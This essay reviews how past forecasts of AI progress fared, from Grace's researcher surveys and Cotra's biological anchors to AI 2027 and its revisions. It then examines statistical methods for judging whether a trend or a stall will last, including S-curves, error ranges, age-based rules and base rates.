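In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared their median dates with events up to 2023. He judged that the researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, usually by only a few years. They correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

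Grace put the same questions to a mostly new group in the summer of 2022, and their forecasts did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the new medians and none came later. But all the new medians were for 2024 or later, so in 2023 a milestone could only be early or still pending. The researchers' stated uncertainty is a fairer test. Eight of the nine milestones came before the date by which they had been given a 10% chance of happening. If those probabilities had been well judged, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever come that early.

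Some of the eight milestones had already happened when the researchers answered the survey. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Respondents may have assumed the question meant something harder. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, met five other milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

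Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. If "hard but not impossible" always means six years away, people will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022, and one of the two groups may be right by luck. Over the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between no change, as expected if researchers had kept to fixed dates, and the six years expected if they had always given the same number of years. The popularity of "15 to 25 years" in Armstrong and Sotala's database may have a similar cause.

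The largest error was in mathematics. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. By November 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The full wording of the milestone also requires the machine to come up with the theorems, so a strict judge might not count it as met. Even so, the 2016 forecast now looks about forty years too late.

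Nobody can yet grade the forecast dates for human-level AI. A more basic problem is that Grace asked for them in two ways that she considered equivalent. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Median for every task | Median for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
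| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the year after ChatGPT appeared, the median date for every task moved 13 years earlier. But in each survey, the two wordings of the question produced answers at least 69 years apart, a gap far larger than the change in either answer. Either 2047 or 2116 could equally well be quoted as the researchers' forecast. The direction of the change is probably more informative than either date.

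### Experts and superforecasters

Specialists in AI may lack practice at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with a tournament for 169 people. About half were experts and half were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting world events. In 2025 the institute compared their answers with what had happened.

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI. Four of the questions covered the International Mathematical Olympiad and tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On these, the superforecasters gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. The superforecasters gave AI roughly a 2% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and the experts about 9%. The same participants were too optimistic about several climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology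 in general. Across all the questions settled by then, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The four questions are related and count as little more than one surprise, since whatever improved models at mathematics helped with most of them. But Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that points the same way. Users beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points overall, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. Forecasting skill helps on questions about AI, though apparently less than on other questions.

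### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published the most detailed forecast of its time based on the growth of computing. She used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One anchor was the capacity of the human brain, and another, far larger, was all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done during evolution. She then projected when a developer could afford that much effective compute.

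In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander returned to Cotra's report, which gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to an earlier summary on Astral Codex Ten, where both pieces appeared. The report's strange biological comparisons turned out to matter little. Cotra was nearly right about how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when the rate was about 200% according to Epoch AI's later figures.

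Mostly because of this, she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. The difference compounds to a factor of about 230 in five years. If the goal was roughly twelve orders of magnitude away, as Alexander puts it, reaching it would take almost 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the actual rate. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up research, gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it, the median became 2030.

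Cotra measured a real trend, but on an easy target rather than at the frontier. Her main source tracked how much computation it took to match a 2012 image classifier. That amount had halved every 16 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers had been working directly on that one test, and nobody could work so directly on transformative AI. But researchers had already made the easy improvements on the classifier, and progress at the frontier was much faster. She wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on this part of her forecast than on any other.

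A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave a less flattering explanation, that social pressure had fixed a respectable answer in advance and Cotra would have adjusted something else to reach it. Alexander replied that almost no other study of algorithmic progress existed for her to use. The commenter pointed out that in 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, mainly because of more thought and conversation rather than new events, so the model could have produced other answers. Outsiders can't determine whether the commenter is right. Transformative AI has not arrived, so it is also too soon to say that 2052 was wrong, and only the model's inputs can be scored so far.

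Cotra underestimated progress again in January 2026. She expected AI to reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had just succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

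In September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week had reached the top of Cotra's first range, with more than three months left in the forecast period. At METR's latest doubling time, the horizon would pass 100 hours around the end of January 2027, so her correction was in the right direction but may prove slightly too large.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later, because a few scenarios with long delays make the median later without changing the most likely year. Newspapers often missed this distinction when they reported that the forecasters had postponed their prediction.

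The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on a test of software repairs was 72% when the group wrote the scenario. The group expected 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

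Other forecasters made similar errors that year. Participants in an AI Digest survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, expected a score of 88% on the same software test by December, but the result was 81%. Their forecast of the leading companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. By August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had dropped some old predictions, added new data, and put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

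AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have given for AGI, which here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The last row adds the shift of about 18 months reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
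|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Neither man kept predicting that AGI was the same number of years away. In 2018 Kokotajlo implied something like 2070, but since November 2020 his median has stayed between 2027 and 2030, while the time left has shrunk from about ten years to three. Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and 2025. Such a long run of revisions in one direction suggests he had been underestimating progress, and he wrote in 2022 that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated it on two benchmarks.

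They revised their forecasts in both directions in 2025 and 2026. They moved them later after correcting their model and seeing evidence that AI was speeding up research less than they had thought. They moved them earlier in April 2026, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to take over coding, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may be sensible, but it means the revision changed the required capability as well as the estimated speed of progress.

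The largest recent change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. On this measure, they think the world is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now all expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, an AI in 2027 will make human AI researchers unnecessary, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

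Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and not about the later step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that excels at everything. People who expect a long wait usually doubt that later step, because AI companies may lack data from other kinds of work. By a different measure, *AI 2027* is far ahead of reality. Naam calculates that it implies 80% time horizons more than 110 times as long as the ones OpenAI and Google see in their own work. Forecasters can therefore currently grade *AI 2027* as slightly too slow if they use an estimate of research speed, or far too fast if they use the success of delegated tasks.

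### Which forecasts err in which direction

The errors look less random when sorted by task.

| Forecast | Task | Years ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's founders, 1957–1967 | Chess, human-level AI | 10 to 30 | Too early |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Technology in everyday use | 10 and 20 | Too early, more so at 20 |
| Researchers, 2016 | Folding laundry, some video games | 4 to 6 | Too early |
| Researchers, 2016 | Proving important theorems | 50 | Too late |
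| Cotra, 2020 | Efficiency of algorithms | 5 | Too slow |
| Researchers, 2022 | Writing and answering questions | 4 to 10 | Too late |
| Tournament, 2022 | Tests of mathematics and knowledge | 3 | Too late |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Mixed measures of progress | 1 | Somewhat too early |

Forecasters have tended to predict dates that were too early for physical tasks and for products that many people must adopt, as the record of driverless cars also suggests. Since about 2020, they have tended to predict dates that were too late for text and mathematics. Correcting all AI forecasts for optimism would have made the errors about text and mathematics worse. The one-year forecasts were off by modest amounts in both directions, but errors over decades are large enough to make a precise date nearly useless.

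These forecasts are still a selected sample, and a failed promise of thinking machines makes a better story than a correct guess about high-school essays. Few people quote Claude Shannon's correct forecast from 1963. He called simulated networks of nerve cells an important line of research with a long-range future, but expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

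Sceptics' records are harder to compile because most sceptics give no dates. Muehlhauser thinks that early AI scientists who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it than the optimists did. He also found Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of then-current methods largely correct, but they don't count in a database of predicted dates. Forecasts of "never" are also hard to grade, because a single success refutes them but no amount of waiting can confirm them. Bar-Hillel's verdict on machine translation looked right for decades, so a 1990 survey of failed predictions would have left it out.

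## Methods for judging whether a trend or a stall will last

Earlier forecasters were often wrong, but their errors don't show whether the line on a new graph will continue. Forecasters have general methods for judging that, most of them developed outside AI. Some of these methods support a trend and a stall equally well, so they can't help anyone choose between the two.

### Why early data do not show the ceiling

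Every physical exponential must slow down eventually, but it is hard to tell where by fitting an S-curve to the data, because an S-curve hardly differs from an exponential until late. When an exponential has reached a fraction x of the ceiling, the logistic curve that matches its early growth has reached x / (1 + x) of the ceiling, and it is below the exponential by that same fraction of the exponential's value.

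A quantity at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential trend, and one at 50% is half as large as the trend. If a measurement may be wrong by a factor of two, as METR's time horizons may be, it cannot show the bend until the quantity is about halfway to its ceiling, with one doubling left. Several measurements with independent errors can together show it sooner. Even then there is little time to notice, because a quantity that initially doubles every seven months goes from 10% of its ceiling to 50% in 22 months.

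Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early data reveal a lot about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling. In one of their examples, growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and then slows. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before the halfway point would not show how high the ceiling is.

Fitted S-curves also tend to put the bend too close to the present and the ceiling too low, near twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept announcing an imminent peak while production has kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but the count was at least ten times as high by the time Sandberg and his co-authors wrote about it. The S-curve fitted to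 METR's time horizons also levelled off too early, and newer models soon exceeded it.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds a series of wrong annual forecasts that solar power was about to level off. These examples were all chosen because they failed, though, and the essay also cites airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engines and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h.

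The best remedy is to learn the ceiling from something other than the curve. An epidemic cannot infect more people than the population contains, and a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so an S-curve is a sensible model for both. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on time horizons. When the limit is unknown, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the curve bends as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance early on.

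Knowing the growth rate helps too, but perhaps less than their simulation implies. They estimated the ceiling of a curve from five noisy points before its bend. The true ceiling was 1, and over 500 trials the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. However, they assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. That range is centred on the right answer, which a forecaster with real data would not know.

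### How wide the range should be

A forecaster who extends a trend also needs to know how far off the result may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random with a standard deviation of K. A shock is permanent. After a bad year, the forecast starts from the worse level, and nobody expects the technology to return to its old line. If the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

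K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in estimating the slope. The second term is larger when the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

With seven past changes and a three-year forecast, the bracket is 3 + 9/7, or about 4.3, so the typical error is 2.1 times a typical yearly shock. Estimating K from the same seven changes multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), here 1.5, which raises the typical error to 2.5 times a typical shock. If a quantity has doubled every year on average and a typical shock multiplies or divides it by 1.35, the central forecast is eightfold growth in three years, but the 95% range runs from 1.8-fold to 37-fold.

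Farmer and Lafond tested the model on cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. At each past date, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew the further ahead the forecast, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of unusually fast or slow improvement tend to come in runs. Adding one number to represent these runs, the same for every technology, made the model consistent with the data. In the example above, this would widen the range to between roughly 1.2-fold and 54-fold.

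They chose that number to match the errors, which partly explains the good fit, but a single number was not guaranteed to work at all 20 distances.

The choice of technologies is another problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, that had not clearly improved over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop, so real forecasts of promising technologies are probably somewhat less accurate.

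Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. DNA sequencing improved fastest of all, and its typical yearly shock was almost as large as its average yearly gain. AI's inputs grow faster than most of these costs fell, so there is reason to keep the forecast ranges wide. A second method of extrapolation, Wright's law, adds little reassurance. It predicts costs from cumulative production instead of time, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases its errors were in the same direction as those of time-based forecasts and similar in size.

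### Predicting from age alone

Sometimes a forecaster knows little about a process except how long it has lasted. A popular rule for such cases gives something that has lasted T years a chance of

T / (T + t)

of lasting at least t more. A seven-year-old trend has a two-in-three chance of lasting another three and a half years, and an even chance of lasting another seven. Astral Codex Ten applies the rule to the rise in AI capabilities since 2019 and gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

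The rule predicts just as strongly that old stalls will last. McCarthy made common sense a goal for programmers in 1959, so by 2018 the problem had been open for 59 years, and the rule implied an 86% chance that it would stay open for another decade. AI systems solved the standard test, the Winograd schemas, within two years, an outcome with only a 3% chance under the rule. But counting from 2011, when Levesque published the test, raises that chance to 22%, and the rule doesn't determine which starting date is right.

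In 2018 the rule also favoured the trend. Neural networks had been improving quickly for about six years, so the rule gave them a two-in-three chance of continuing to do so for three more. The two predictions conflict only if improving neural networks also gives them common sense. That was the point in dispute, and the rule cannot settle it because it is based only on how long the trend and the stall have already lasted.

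The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made famous the rule that a process has an even chance of reaching twice its current age. He argued that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a process's life. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that this justifies giving the process an even chance of being in its first half only when its age is unknown. Once the age is known, the chance depends on how long such processes usually last. A 90-year-old, for example, does not have an even chance of reaching 180.

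Caves recommends using the rule only when a process has no identifiable time scale. In 1996 Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917. Under the rule, they had a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If each of 30 teams had an equal chance every year, the figure would be 26%. They won in 2005. One result proves little, but the second calculation used a relevant fact that the first left out, the number of teams. AI forecasters also have relevant knowledge, such as how fast manufacturers can supply chips.

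Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, reach the same formula by a different route, for events that happen at a constant but unknown rate. Their version also covers events that have happened before. If there were S of them in a fixed period of T years, the chance of none in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Counting that as one break in seven years lowers the chance that the pace will hold for the next three and a half years from 67% to 44%. The next break could be a slowdown or another acceleration.

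Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula does badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. For example, it gives a problem posed a year ago an even chance of being solved within the next year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* criticizes the older rule on which their formula is based on similar grounds, and recommends starting from how often comparable events have happened.

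### Base rates for old problems and sudden jumps

Mathematics provides such a record for long-open problems. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* examined conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that half were solved within about 117 years. The data fit a constant chance of about 0.6% a year that a conjecture will be solved, whatever its age. On that basis, a problem open for 59 years would have a 6% chance of being solved in the next decade, compared with 14% under the age rule. The list is biased in several ways. People may forget old unsolved conjectures, and a conjecture may become famous because it is hard.

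At this rate, mathematicians should solve about one in a hundred notable conjectures every 20 months. In the six months from May to November 2026, AI solved or helped to solve at least four famous problems: Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis, Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which an OpenAI model disproved, and the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 according to Fortune (2026). The comparison is rough because nobody drew up the list in advance, but the old rate comes from a period when only people worked on these problems.

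Erdős left hundreds of open problems that vary widely in difficulty, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in January a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 of them, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team's agent solved 9 of 353, for a few hundred dollars each. The two sets differ, so the success rates are not strictly comparable, but a forecaster who watched the minor problems would have seen the old base rate failing before most of the famous ones were solved.

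AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) provides base rates for sudden jumps, in which a technology gains more than a century's progress at its previous rate all at once. It found ten events that clearly qualified, including the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. Such jumps occurred in 32% of the 38 trends, but the average rate was only about one per thousand years of each trend, which implies a 1% chance per decade. This is roughly an upper limit, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

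Neither chess programs nor AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, made a jump of ten years. This offers limited reassurance, because the size of a jump in years depends on how fast the trend was already rising. For a time horizon that doubles every seven months, a century's progress is 171 doublings, which no invention could deliver. DeepSeek gained about a year's progress on Epoch AI's index by adding reasoning training to an existing model. A gain of that size matters a great deal to an AI forecaster, but this count would leave it out.

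### Testing whether the hard problem responds

The trend and bottleneck arguments differ on whether scores on the hard problem rise when the input does, which researchers can measure. Bayes' rule shows how much the result should change a forecast. The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false.

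In the earlier example of common sense in 2018, the age rule gives starting odds of 10 to 59, or a 14% chance, that the stall would end within ten years. Suppose researchers then train language models of the same design with very different amounts of computing and give them all the same common-sense puzzles.

The chance that scores clearly rise might be 60% if the stall will end within the decade and 15% if it will last. The first figure should not be much higher, because the method that ends a stall may not exist yet, as with Go in 2005. The second allows for larger models picking up more shortcuts, which can raise scores even during a lasting stall. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, and clearly rising scores would bring the odds that the stall ends within the decade to 40 to 59.

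| Result | Chance if the stall ends within ten years | Chance if it lasts | Updated chance that it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rise with computing | 60% | 15% | 40% |
| Scores stay flat | 40% | 85% | 7% |

A second rise, on new puzzles designed to prevent shortcuts, would be stronger evidence. With likelihoods of 60% and 10%, it would raise the chance from 40% to 80%. The full increase is justified only if an error in the first test is unlikely to recur in the second.

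These likelihoods are judgements, and a sceptic may choose others. Someone who thinks that shortcuts would raise the scores 40% of the time, even in a lasting stall, should move only from 14% to 20% after the first test. The disagreement then narrows to how often shortcuts raise scores, which both sides can investigate with better puzzles.

Flat scores count strongly against the present method, but as with Go and the ARC puzzles, a new method may be close.

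### Splitting a trend into its inputs

Where capability does respond, the next problem is to find out which input is responsible, since the inputs may not keep growing together. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use the formula

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. The estimate of α comes from the share of income that US research organisations do not spend on staff, which is about 0.20. If nothing else changes, output then grows a fifth as fast as computing, so when computing doubles every two years, output doubles every ten. AI papers and patents have also doubled about every ten years.

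The match depends on the number of researchers growing slowly. If that number doubled every 20 years, output would double every seven years under the formula. The match also depends on how output is measured. Douglas and Verstyuk's index of machine-learning results doubled every two and a half to three years, although part of its rise comes from researchers adding new tests.

They suspect that AI's share of all computing has grown. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. The computing used for leading models doubled about every six months over that period, and a fifth of that growth rate gives a doubling every two and a half years. That slower rate fits the index well, but they chose this explanation after seeing the mismatch, and it makes the fit to papers worse.

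The forecast depends heavily on the weight given to computing. Cotra used a weight of one half in her calculation for Anthropic, which means that output would double every four years if computing doubled every two. The forecast also depends on the assumption about researchers. If computing stopped growing, progress would continue under Douglas and Verstyuk's formula as long as companies hired more people, but it would stop under the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Both formulas can fit the same past data because computing and research staff have both been growing.

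### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

None of these methods can predict when AI will solve a task on which every system still scores zero. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters should ask how hard such a task is instead of extrapolating from what AI can do now. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne thought that computers would be most productive where programmers could write down the procedure. Neural networks soon learned many tasks for which nobody could write a procedure. Andrew Ng's 2016 list of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics.

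Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better versions of existing models, but objects that it leaves out every task that AI will learn to do later.

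Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. People reach the age of 30 after about a billion seconds, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train a system for any mental task that people can do, given the right algorithm. The largest training runs had already passed that figure. Developers still lacked the algorithm, which evolution produced using less than 10^45 operations, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics.

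Developers had used at most about 10^30 operations in total by 2025. Erdil assumes they will find an algorithm as good as the brain's when the total is somewhere between 10^30 and 10^45, with every order of magnitude equally likely. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which covers 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude and so gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. But he argues that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

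The calculation mostly reflects the range Erdil chose. If the search could take at most 10^36 operations, the same method would give 50% instead of 20%. The method also counts all of developers' computing as a search for algorithms, although most of it trains or runs models whose design is already settled. Erdil concedes that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level.

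A 2023 study treated a task's need for scientific skills as a reason to expect that language models would have difficulty automating it. Erdil predicted the opposite, based on Moravec's paradox, and the mathematical results of 2026 support this prediction.

His probabilities are harder to check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field has no settled forecasts of human-level AI to calibrate its methods against. They want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions of influential models based on computing, as researchers do in climate science. Farmer and Lafond could test their formula on thousands of past forecasts, but a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 is a single forecast, and neither outcome would show that 10% was correct.
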